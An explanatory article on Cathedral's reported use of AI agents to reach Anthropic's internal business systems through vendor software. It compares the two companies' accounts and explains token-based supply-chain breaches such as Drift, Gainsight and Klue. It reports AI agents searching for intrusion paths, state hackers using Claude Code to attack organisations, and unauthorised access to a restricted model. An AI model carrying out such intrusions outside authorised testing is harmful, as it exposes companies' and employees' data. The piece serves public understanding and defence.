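# The October 2026 intrusion by AI agents into Anthropic's business systems

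## What happened between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, an American cybersecurity start-up a few months old, disclosed that it had used AI agents to look for ways into the systems of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach internal information, including meeting transcripts, salaries and staff messages, through business software that Anthropic gets from outside vendors. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got into a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the models themselves, and that it overstated its findings. Cathedral did the work under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders who find security flaws, though Anthropic says Cathedral did not follow the programme's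 rules.

The public learned of the intrusion on 26 October from *The Washington Post*, whose reporters had read a draft of Cathedral's report and had statements from Anthropic. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, gave one of the fuller English accounts the same day, before Anthropic had answered Gizmodo's request for comment. Most other coverage draws on the *Post*'s story, so agreement among outlets is not independent confirmation. It matters more which of the two companies made a claim and whether the other accepts it.

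### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is a language model that works toward a goal by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps with little human direction. It can spend hours running commands and using the output of each to choose the next, which makes it well suited to the slow, repetitive work of searching a large system for weak points.

A weak point of this kind is called a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. One vulnerability is often not enough to reach anything valuable, so an intruder usually has to combine several weaknesses and permissions. The whole sequence, from outside the company to its data, is called an *access path*. Cathedral's main claim is about how fast its agents found such paths.

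*Third-party software* means programs a company buys or rents from an outside vendor. Anthropic builds Claude itself, but its salespeople, recruiters and IT department use much the same sort of products as those at other companies.

A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Typically, a company hires a firm to do this, and the two agree beforehand what the testers may access. A *bug bounty programme* is a standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities within published rules. Cathedral did roughly what penetration testers do and relied on Anthropic's bug bounty programme for permission. Some coverage, including *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), instead refers to a vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test a company's systems and report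 what they find.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside Anthropic's control. They are usually an AI company's most closely guarded asset, which is why the coverage repeatedly discusses whether Cathedral came close to accessing them.

### Who ran the agents

Cathedral's four founders, Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, all worked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. Kliger later became chief data officer at the Pentagon. Before DOGE, Farritor and Elez worked at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Elez resigned from DOGE over racist social media posts but soon got his job back. Yildirim credits Musk with rehiring him, while *Ex-DOGE staff launch AI military cyber startup valued at $1.4 billion* (2026),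 a Reuters story carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News, mentions the support of President Trump and Vice President Vance.

That Reuters story, from 22 July 2026, first made the company's valuation and mission public. Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The Silicon Valley venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round and took seats on the board. Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, both allies of Trump, hold those seats, according to Yildirim.

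*Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cathedral as a military cybersecurity company that had until then worked in stealth, with little or no public presence. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that it wanted government contracts for offensive and defensive AI-driven cyber operations against adversaries including China, and that it was looking into buying a data centre or finding a partner with dedicated computing power.

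Cathedral had some of the contracts by October. The most detailed of the later accounts, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), cites a senior Trump administration official who asked for anonymity. The official said that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral, and that the administration was working with the company on exercises that simulate AI-related confrontations. Tangermann (2026) reports "at least three" agencies in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Neither account names the agencies or gives the value of the contracts.

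凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cathedral went after Anthropic to draw attention to the security problems of America's leading AI developers. A Cathedral spokesperson declined to comment. The explanation fits Kliger's earlier work at the Pentagon, where he took part in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained research from the most advanced AI laboratories. It also suits Cathedral's commercial interests, because the company sells AI security to the government.

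### From the first attempts to publication

The order of events is fairly clear, even though hardly any of the steps has an exact date.

| When | What happened | On whose word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several days, dates undisclosed | Cathedral tries to break into Anthropic's own software and fails | Anthropic |
| Afterwards, in under 12 hours | Cathedral's agents find access paths through third-party business software | Cathedral |
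| Before Cathedral's report to Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring flags some of the activity | Anthropic |
| Earlier in October 2026 | Cathedral reports its findings to Anthropic through the programme, and also tells the vendor | Cathedral |
| 26 October 2026 | *The Washington Post* publishes its story about the draft report | Public record |

Anthropic says that Cathedral's researchers spent several days directly attacking software Anthropic had written, without success, before turning to the tools Anthropic gets from other companies. *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, a report in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, reasonably concludes that "less than 12 hours" covers only the successful phase of the search. No outlet reports Cathedral's side of the earlier days, so it is unclear whether Cathedral accepts Anthropic's account of them, or whether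 the same agents did the failed work.

In the successful phase, the agents automated the search for access paths in applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Le Monde Informatique. They did not get in by attacking Claude or the infrastructure Anthropic trains it on. Little else about the technique is public.

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral says it disclosed the findings to Anthropic through the testing programme earlier in October. Only this account fits Anthropic's statements. Chowdhary dates the disclosure to 26 October, and the opening sentence of the same 凤凰网 article gives 29 October, but each is the date the article was published, and neither can be the day Anthropic learned of the findings. *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas* (Batista, 2026), a Brazilian report from 26 October, already says that Anthropic had disabled the affected software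 and notified the federal authorities, which it could hardly have done if it received the findings three days later. Batista correctly gives 26 October as the date the case became public.

Stories continued to appear through that week, including *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) on the 28th, but the intrusion happened before the dates on these stories. The private disclosure took place in the first weeks of October, before the 26th. The intrusion happened before that, though neither company has given the day, and the failed attempts may have begun in September.

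### What Cathedral reached

According to Cathedral's draft report, the access paths led to:

- transcripts of internal meetings
- salaries and details of job offers
- messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, including discussions of Anthropic's advanced models

Anthropic's description of the same access is drier. It speaks of a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, and says that these included:

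- business contact information for customers and partners
- some basic user account records

These lists overlap less than one might expect from two accounts of the same event. Anthropic's admission that Cathedral got into some of its human resources systems supports the draft on pay and job offers, which such systems normally hold. The meeting transcripts and Slack messages are harder to assess, because Anthropic neither confirms nor denies them in the statements that reached the press. Batista lists the transcripts in a table under "access demonstrated", but that entry is based on Cathedral's claim. Anthropic could easily have denied a claim this specific if it were false, and it did deny others, so the draft is probably right here. Still, Cathedral is so far the only source for the Slack messages about advanced models, which are the most sensitive item on either list.

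It is also unclear what "reached" means. Le Monde Informatique writes of information that was potentially accessible. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish news agency report, refers to information the agents were able to access, and 凤凰网 treats it as data that Cathedral did access. An agent that finds a way into a store of 10,000 messages might open one to prove that it can, or copy them all. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. That suggests its access was closer to opening one message than to copying them all, but Cathedral has published no count, and Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its activity.

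The "user account records" are also ambiguous, because Anthropic has not said in any of its reported statements whether these are accounts of Claude users or accounts on its internal tools. Batista refers to limited records relating to customers and employees, which could mean either. If the account records include Claude users, then "customers' conversations were safe" is true but incomplete, since a record that someone holds an account is also customer information.

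### What Anthropic says stayed out of reach

Anthropic says the researchers did not gain access to source code (the text of its programs as engineers write it), model weights or the conversations of Claude's users. The denial covers both the messages customers send and Claude's replies.

Outlets word the denial about code differently. Yildirim refers to "source code" without qualification, 凤凰网 to the code of Anthropic's AI systems, and Batista to the source code of the models. Under the narrower versions, the denial could be true even if scripts or settings in the IT department's own tools were exposed. The differences may only reflect loose paraphrase and translation.

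There is reason to believe Anthropic's statement that the agents did not reach the weights, the code or the conversations, though a company's assurance that an intruder missed its most valuable property would not normally deserve much trust. Cathedral would know if its agents had reached any of these, and it had every incentive to lead its report with that. Although the two companies disagree about a good deal, none of the accounts of Cathedral's draft mentions the weights, the code or the conversations.

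Neither company has publicly addressed whether someone who meant harm could have gone on from the systems Cathedral reached to something more valuable.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic said in a statement, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us". The company added that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day.

"Some" means that part of the activity triggered no alert, or at least that Anthropic does not claim all of it did. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert, in which case Anthropic noticed an intrusion in progress and stopped it within hours, without help. It could also mean the day of Cathedral's report, in which case the alert came first but the intruders kept their access until they announced themselves, which is much less impressive. Most readers will assume the first meaning, but no outlet reports a time for the alert,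 the report or the cut-off that would settle the question.

Anthropic also says that it closed the exposed access paths. 凤凰网 reports that the company disabled the business software involved and switched it back on only after the vendor confirmed a fix. This was a strong measure, because a sales or recruiting team that loses one of its tools loses working days. Anthropic had to rely on the vendor for the repair because it could not correct a flaw in another company's product.

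Anthropic also informed federal officials, but it has not said publicly which ones or when. The government had a second source in Cathedral's report, which the anonymous official said was circulating inside the administration and had raised national security concerns there.

Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral exploited the vulnerabilities. The strength of that assurance depends on how far back the records go and how much they capture, and vendors may hold some of the records for third-party software. A more careful intruder than Cathedral, with no plan to report what it had done, would have tried to leave fewer traces. The statement is therefore only partly reassuring, and Anthropic worded it with about the right amount of caution.

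### What both companies confirm, and what neither has disclosed

The two companies agree on only a few points. Both say that Cathedral got into internal business systems at Anthropic through vulnerabilities in third-party software, and that it reported findings to Anthropic. Both also place the work in the context of Anthropic's testing programme, whatever they think of Cathedral's conduct.

Two of the best-known parts of the story are not among the points both sides have confirmed. The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral. Anthropic has not contested it in any reported statement, and has only added that days of failed attempts came first. Anthropic has also not confirmed how much of the work the agents did by themselves. In the statements that reached the press, it refers only to Cathedral's researchers and Cathedral's activity. The failed attempts, the early alert, the same-day cut-off and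 the absence of other intruders are all known only from Anthropic's own account.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of it. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to read the draft. He accepted that the researchers had found significant problems. His judgment is evidence that the flaws existed, but it does not settle how long the agents took or what Anthropic's monitors detected and when.

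At the end of October these facts were still missing from the public record:

- **The vendor.** Cathedral withheld the name for security reasons. Even the number is uncertain: some accounts speak of one supplier and some of several.
- **The flaws.** Nobody has said whether they were errors in the vendor's code, careless settings on Anthropic's side, or a mixture. Much of the blame turns on this.
- **The models behind the agents.** Cathedral has not said whether it used its own models, a freely downloadable one, or a commercial one such as Claude.
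- **The human share.** It is not public how many people directed the agents, or how often they stepped in.
- **The quantity of data.** "Limited set" is Anthropic's phrase and "absolute minimum" is Cathedral's position. Neither comes with a number of records, messages or people affected.

凤凰网 notes that several companies besides Anthropic use the vendor's software for administration and sales. If the flaws were in the product, those companies were vulnerable too until the vendor fixed them. No report says whether anyone told those companies or checked their systems for intruders.

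## How Cathedral, Anthropic and outside observers read the episode

The press has carried four main readings of the intrusion, from Cathedral, Anthropic, the senior Trump administration official who asked for anonymity, and Alex Stamos, the security chief who read Cathedral's draft for *The Washington Post*. All four accept that Cathedral found real flaws and got inside, but they disagree about how much can be concluded from that. Cathedral's text was still a draft in late October, as Chowdhary notes, so the company may yet put its case differently.

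### Cathedral's warning to American companies

Cathedral argues from the strong to the weak. In steps, its case is:

1. Anthropic is among the most technically advanced organisations in America.
2. Cathedral's agents still found ways to its internal information in under 12 hours.
3. Those ways ran through ordinary business software, which almost every company uses.
4. Therefore almost every company is exposed to an attacker with similar agents.

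Yildirim quotes Cathedral's draft as saying that this "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". 凤凰网 reports that the same draft makes a broader claim, that there is a serious mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defences around the country's most vulnerable technology.

The warning is sounder than the argument for it. Skill at building language models is weak evidence that a company sets up its recruiting software carefully, and a bank whose regulators have long asked about its suppliers may well do better than Anthropic. But the warning doesn't depend on Anthropic being unusually careful, since a flaw in the vendor's product would have exposed the vendor's other customers too.

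Cathedral has described one success, and no outlet reports whether it tried the same thing on other companies and failed. One success proves that such an intrusion is possible, but a hospital or a retailer can't work out from it how likely one is.

The claim about a mismatch is even harder to establish from a single case, because it compares attackers in general with defenders in general. Stamos had already made a similar argument that does not depend on the intrusion. *'Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that attackers will run freely downloadable models on cheap hardware at almost no cost, while defenders cannot pay retail prices for the best models and also repair decades of old code. "Patch Tuesday" is the day each month when Microsoft releases security fixes, and the title is his forecast that criminals will use those fixes almost at once.

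### The official's fear of foreign states

According to 凤凰网, the unnamed official compared what Anthropic controls to material of almost nuclear-weapons grade, and was shocked at how little time Cathedral needed to get into Anthropic's sensitive systems. Tangermann quotes the official as inferring that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, then potentially "the Chinese aren't far behind".

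As an argument, it comes to this:

1. Anthropic holds something nearly as dangerous as nuclear material.
2. A few young people with a new company got into its sensitive systems within hours.
3. A foreign state has more people, money and patience than they do, and no programme rules to respect.
4. Therefore a foreign state may soon be able to do the same, or worse.

The official's argument depends on an unstated comparison of resources, which is its strongest premise. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. "Not far behind" may even be too mild, since hackers who were working that way a year earlier may have had little catching up to do.

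The phrase "a bunch of kids" understates Cathedral's resources. It had $160 million and a former Pentagon chief data officer among its founders, so its success is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal gang could do, though this caveat hardly matters when judging what China could do.

The doubtful inference is that breaking into a company's systems means getting hold of what the company controls. Someone who breaks into the payroll office of a weapons laboratory does not have its plutonium. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems and, by its own account, could also read some of what Anthropic's researchers write to each other. How alarming that is depends on what they write and on whether the business systems give access to more sensitive ones.

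This kind of access does fit a fear that Yildirim describes among officials in Washington, who worry that Chinese hackers could obtain Anthropic's trade secrets and use them to reproduce its models or perhaps surpass them. Chat messages can contain trade secrets, so a spy might benefit without reaching the model weights. The official was also speaking in a tense month, after the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee earlier in October who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used.

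### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic accepts that the intrusion happened and disputes its size. Its case is:

1. Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software for several days and failed.
2. Through vendors' software, it reached only a limited set of business systems.
3. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.
4. Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations.
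5. Therefore Cathedral has overstated what its findings mean for national security.

This view draws on what security specialists call defence in depth. No company can keep every intruder out of every system, so a sensible one puts its strongest protection around what matters most and monitors the rest. By that standard, a defender has partly succeeded when an intruder gets only as far as the sales contacts and sets off an alarm. The standard is fair, since few large companies would pass if the test were whether anyone had ever got in.

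The reply doesn't establish whether Anthropic's defences stopped Cathedral or Cathedral stopped itself. If the agents halted because their operators wanted to keep access to a minimum, as Cathedral says, the untouched weights are evidence of the operators' restraint but little evidence of how well the weights were protected. The failed attack on Anthropic's own software is better evidence of its defences, because Cathedral was trying to get in. But that was one team working for several days, and a foreign intelligence service could keep trying for a year.

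Anthropic's objection is also narrower than some coverage implies. Tangermann writes that the company "appeared to downplay the severity" of the hack, which fairly describes its tone. But in its reported statements, Anthropic disputes the implications for national security and does not say that other companies can stop worrying about their business software. A reader could accept both Cathedral's warning to American companies and Anthropic's complaint of exaggeration without contradiction.

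### Stamos and other outside readers

Stamos, who ran security at Yahoo and Facebook before joining Cognition, accepted that the problems were significant. According to 凤凰网's summary, he also said that every company faces risk from outside applications that connect to its systems, and that this is a hard problem. He still thought Anthropic had fallen short in managing its suppliers and could have done better.

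He seems to reason that every large company depends on outside software and nobody has a complete answer to the danger, but some companies apply the partial answers better than others. In his apparent view, Anthropic bears part of the blame for a problem it did not create, because Cathedral found weaknesses that better management of suppliers would have reduced. His reported remarks don't include the point about partial answers, but "could have done better" makes no sense without it.

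This is the most modest of the four readings and the easiest to accept. It makes Cathedral's account somewhat less novel, since trouble with vendors is much older than AI agents. It also makes Anthropic's account somewhat less reassuring, since a customer decides which vendors to use and what their programs may access. Its main limitation is that Stamos was judging from Cathedral's draft. No outlet reports that he saw Anthropic's records, so his criticism of the company relies largely on the account of the people who broke in. Tangermann attributes a similar criticism to "experts", but 凤凰网, which gives the reactions in more detail, names only Stamos.

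Two other outsiders worry more about what AI companies keep in ordinary office software than about the vendor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, called the access to Anthropic's Slack the scariest of the recent hacks. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack because nobody has time to work out something better. He thinks the industry has been lucky so far because most of the important intruders were testers or well-meaning hackers, and that this luck will not last. He treats the Slack access as established, although only Cathedral has claimed it.

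An Anthropic employee had made much the same complaint a month before the news of Cathedral's findings broke. 凤凰网 reports that he resigned publicly in September and accused the company of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly, partly because it relied on conventional commercial software. He wrote on X that such technology should not come out of a private company's Slack channels.

### What each party stands to gain

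Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies as well as the government, so its draft describes a need that its products meet. Since it works on both attack and defence, a gap between them benefits both sides of its business.

It also gained from the choice of target, because a break-in at Anthropic is more newsworthy than one at a furniture retailer. A later story shows how the name attracts attention. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported flaws that another security firm had found in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced. The headline named Anthropic, though the researchers had not reported any breach of its own systems.

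Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that US regulators require before such a sale, is dated 26 October, the day of the *Post*'s story. By 19 November the company had gone public, at a valuation that Matthews puts at about $2 trillion. It had an obvious reason to want the intrusion to look small in those weeks. A security lapse was also more embarrassing because the company's stated public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Nothing public suggests that Cathedral or the *Post* chose the date because of the filing.

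Reassurance does not serve all of Anthropic's interests. Dotan, Weber and colleagues observed in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from tools for cyber defence. General alarm about AI attackers might therefore bring Anthropic customers, though alarm about its own defences would not.

The official belongs to an administration that had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk to national security. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this unprecedented for an American company. The Pentagon also put Anthropic on a list of companies banned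 from federal systems, according to 凤凰网. Yildirim links to a Gizmodo report that a judge has called the blacklisting illegal. The conflict widened in June with a ban on Fable 5, then Anthropic's new model. By October the administration was also a customer of Cathedral.

Gavin Kliger connects the two disputes. Yildirim, linking to Reuters, notes that he was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic; he later co-founded Cathedral. DefenseScoop (2026) covered his appointment as the Pentagon's chief data officer on 6 March, two days after the formal notice. The Pentagon said the post would have him "working directly with America's frontier AI labs" (RNZ, *Pentagon's new AI chief has shared white supremacist, misogynist content*, 2026).

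If Kliger helped decide to issue the notice, he did so before he held that post, perhaps during his earlier work for DOGE at the Defense Department. He may instead have inherited the dispute after the notice was issued. The accounts don't specify which, or what he did. Anthropic has some reason to wonder whether Cathedral's choice of target was purely professional, but no source reports that the old dispute influenced it.

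Stamos has interests too, but he has also publicly sided with Anthropic. Cognition's main product, the coding agent Devin, competes with Claude Code, and he has said he will help Cognition bring out new security products. But Constantin reports that in June, four months before criticising Anthropic, Stamos signed an open letter in which about 100 security professionals argued that the ban on Fable 5 hurt defenders more than hackers.

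### How much an interest should count

Cathedral would profit from a wave of AI-driven intrusions, so it has a motive to predict one. That motive does not make the prediction false, and such a wave may still be coming.

A speaker's interest in the outcome makes a statement less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would call an intrusion "limited" 95 times in 100 if it was limited, and 80 times in 100 if it was not. A reader who began at even odds should then put the probability that the intrusion was limited at 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%. The statement is only weak evidence for Anthropic's account. A reader who wants to know more needs evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's word.

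The calculation changes when a party says something that hurts its own interests. Anthropic is unlikely to have confirmed that outsiders got into its human resources systems if the story was false. If it would confirm such a story 60 times in 100 when true and once in 100 when false, the same reader should now be about 98% sure that it is true. Fortune (2026) describes a comparable case from June, when media reports said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to give out information about software vulnerabilities simply by rephrasing a question. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from inventing a weakness in Anthropic's model.

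Claims that an opponent could disprove also deserve more trust than vague ones. These include Anthropic's denial about the weights and Cathedral's "under 12 hours", which Anthropic could check against its own logs. The denial is also more credible because US law punishes companies that mislead investors while selling them shares. Descriptions such as "wake-up call" and "overstated" can't be disproved, and self-interest is most likely to have shaped them.

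### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about who was at fault for the software route. Anthropic contrasts its own software with its vendors', which places the weakness with the vendors. Stamos attributes part of it to how Anthropic managed its suppliers. Cathedral's warning applies in either case, but companies would need to respond differently. Vendors have to fix errors in their own code, while each customer can restrict a program that has more access than it needs.

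The readings by Cathedral and the official also depend on the AI agents having made a real difference. If a few skilled people could have found the same paths in a similar time, the episode mainly shows that business software was badly protected, and it gives little support to the claim that attack has outrun defence. Stamos's reading would still hold in that case. Anthropic's account of the failed days also matters, because if the same agents did that work, there was a clear limit to what they could do.

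The readings also differ on how valuable the information was. Anthropic describes business contacts and basic account records, which sound of little value, while the official and Mowshowitz are thinking of research secrets. Both views could be accurate about different parts of what Cathedral reached, since a Slack channel may hold routine messages or the plan for the next model. The official's fear depends more on the value of the information than on how quickly Cathedral got in.

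The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral kept the rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers must report any data they access inadvertently and keep a vulnerability to themselves until Anthropic gives written notice. If Cathedral broke these rules, the flaws would still be real, but its account of the 12 hours would be less reliable, because a company that left activity out of its report to Anthropic might also have left it out of that account. Anthropic could know that the report was incomplete only if it had its own evidence of what Cathedral did, and it could show that evidence to an independent reviewer without naming the vendor.

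## How third-party software gives a way into a company

Anthropic stresses that Cathedral got in through vendors' software, not Anthropic's own. How much that excuses Anthropic depends on how a vendor's program gets access to a company's data.

### How a vendor's program gets its access

Suppose a sales manager buys a program that summarises her calls with customers. The program needs to read her calendar and save its summaries in the customer database, so she connects it to both. A screen lists what the program will be able to read or change, and she approves. The company now has two *integrations*, standing connections that let one program read or change data in another.

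The calendar and the database each issue the integration an *access token*, a digital key that it uses instead of the manager's password. Much business software does this under a standard called OAuth. Tokens are safer than shared passwords because the company can cancel one without affecting anything else and can restrict it to certain kinds of data. But a token usually works for anyone who presents it. It also bypasses the second check that protects many office accounts, such as a code on an employee's phone, because the manager already passed that check when she approved the connection.

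The vendor keeps the tokens on its own servers, alongside those of its other customers. An outsider who gets hold of a token, or takes control of the program that uses it, can get any data the token permits from the database without any security failure at the manager's company.

The theft is also hard to detect. Microsoft (2026), which investigated a year of thefts from companies' customer records, found that the intruders' activity often looked the same as normal use. They worked through programs the victims had approved, so there were few suspicious log-ins to set off alarms. Often the best clue is the amount of data requested, as when a program that normally reads a few dozen records an hour suddenly requests all of them. If Cathedral's agents worked through a connection like this, Anthropic deserves some credit for flagging even part of their activity.

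A company's risk grows with the number of vendors it uses. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a company can be careful with its own code and still be more likely than not to face a breach at one of its vendors. Vendors also attract thieves because one vendor can lead to hundreds of companies. After the Canadian market intelligence company Klue lost control of its customers' connections in June 2026, Jason Smith, who runs it, said, "A single compromise can ripple across many organizations" (Nichols, 2026, *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*).

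### Four ways it goes wrong

Four different failures can give an outsider this kind of access, and different people have to put each of them right.

- A *product flaw* is an error in the vendor's code that lets an outsider see or do something the program should prevent. Customers that run the program are exposed until the vendor repairs it.
- In a *vendor breach*, someone gets into the vendor's own systems, perhaps through an employee's account, and takes what the vendor holds for its customers. The product itself may have no errors at all.
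- With a *stolen token*, the outsider has the key and can go straight to the customer's data. Tokens often come from a vendor breach, but people also leave them in files, chat messages and old code.
- *Over-wide permissions* are the customer's doing. The company lets a program read more than it needs, or leaves it connected after everyone has stopped using it. Either way it breaks the rule of *least privilege*, under which each user, program or agent gets only the access its task needs.

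Intrusions usually combine several of these weaknesses. For example, an intruder breaks into a vendor, steals the tokens stored there and uses them to collect as much data as the customers' permissions allow. Overly broad permissions seldom let anyone in by themselves, but they greatly affect how much an intruder finds.

One common trick requires no failure by a vendor. Microsoft describes callers who posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a program that looked like a genuine tool for moving data but that the callers controlled. This approval gave the thieves valid access, so they didn't need to steal a token.

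### Which of the four fits Cathedral's test

A flaw in the software fits the public facts best, mainly because Anthropic kept the software switched off until the vendor confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic could have narrowed its own permissions or cancelled its own tokens without the vendor, so its decision to wait suggests that something on the vendor's side needed repair.

This isn't conclusive, because a vendor might also call it a fix when it changes an unsafe default setting or replaces keys it had left exposed. 凤凰网 writes that Cathedral exploited 漏洞 in the software, but the Chinese word is about as broad as "vulnerability" and needn't mean an error in the code.

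A breach of the vendor is the least likely of the four, though nobody has publicly ruled it out. There is no account of Cathedral breaking into the vendor's systems, and Anthropic could not have authorised it to, since a customer cannot give permission to attack somebody else's servers.

The agents may well have found and used tokens along the way. A single sales or recruiting program would not normally store everything on Cathedral's list. Either the agents found weaknesses in several programs, or one program had connections to the others. Chowdhary writes of "vendors", which would fit several weak programs, but no one has described how the agents got from one store of data to the next.

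The programs' permissions are the least settled part of the public account. Stamos's criticism of how Anthropic managed its suppliers would make sense if the programs had more access than they needed, but neither company has published what the programs could read. Even if the vendor's mistake let the agents in, the permissions Anthropic gave the programs may explain why the agents found so much.

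### The Drift and Gainsight thefts

The best-documented case of this kind began on 8 August 2025. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, offered an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to the Salesforce database where they kept their customer records. Intruders breached Salesloft and stole the tokens for those connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes what the thieves did over the next ten days. They counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's database, and exported large volumes of data. Then they searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys to Amazon's cloud. Support cases are a sensible place to look because people paste credentials into messages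 when they ask for help. The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but the logs survived.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that on 9 August the thieves had also read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its office software. The tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not read the rest of each company's mail.

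Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The British security publication teiss gives figures of roughly 760 companies and 1.5 billion records. Google's number is safer to use because Google investigated the thefts and claims only that the organisations may have been victims.

The August thefts led to more thefts in November 2025. Gainsight makes software that helps companies keep their customers, and it also connects to Salesforce. That month Salesforce noticed unusual activity in Gainsight's applications and cancelled their tokens. Microsoft says that the intruders took account details, contacts and support cases.

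There are three very different figures for the damage:

- ShinyHunters, an extortion group that had claimed the Drift thefts, said it used secrets from them to get into 285 more Salesforce databases, as teiss reported.
- Google counted more than 200 that might have been affected, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*.
- Gainsight's chief executive said that only a handful of customers had data affected, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*.

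An extortion group has an incentive to report a high number, and a vendor to report a low one. The figures may also measure different things, since an intruder can open a database without taking anything. TechRadar reports that the group named Atlassian, CrowdStrike and LinkedIn among its victims, and that none of the three had confirmed it.

The earlier arithmetic is also too optimistic in treating breaches as independent. As the link between the two thefts shows, keys stolen from one vendor can be used to break into the next.

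### Vendor intrusions in 2026

Intruders can reach security companies this way too. When an intruder used Klue's integrations to read customers' sales data, at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that they were affected, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names Huntress and Tanium among the security vendors whose data the intruder exposed. Klue noticed the activity on 12 June, and Microsoft lists queries through the Klue integration from 11 June.

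Anyone who followed the Klue case could have reached Cathedral's conclusion, that almost every company is exposed, four months before Cathedral's draft.

Online shops had a similar problem in September. Gonzales (2026), in *BigCommerce Data Breach*, describes how compromised credentials for Ribon, an outside application, exposed data that merchants on the BigCommerce platform held about their customers. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

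An intruder can get into a company through a tool that a single employee uses. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, traced an intrusion in April to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used (Vercel, 2026). The intruder compromised the tool, took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into their Vercel account. From there the intruder read settings that a limited group of Vercel's customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. Such settings often contain passwords and keys. Vercel says that the compromise of Context.ai potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

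Anthropic had its own warning that month. It had announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small group from a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where the model was by combining that member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up.

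Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and also had access to other unreleased models. There is no report that the group took customer data or model weights. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment.

Of the four categories, the Mythos case comes closest to a vendor breach, but it isn't an exact fit because someone who already had access provided the way in. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Six months before the news about Cathedral, Anthropic therefore had good reason to examine closely what its suppliers could access.

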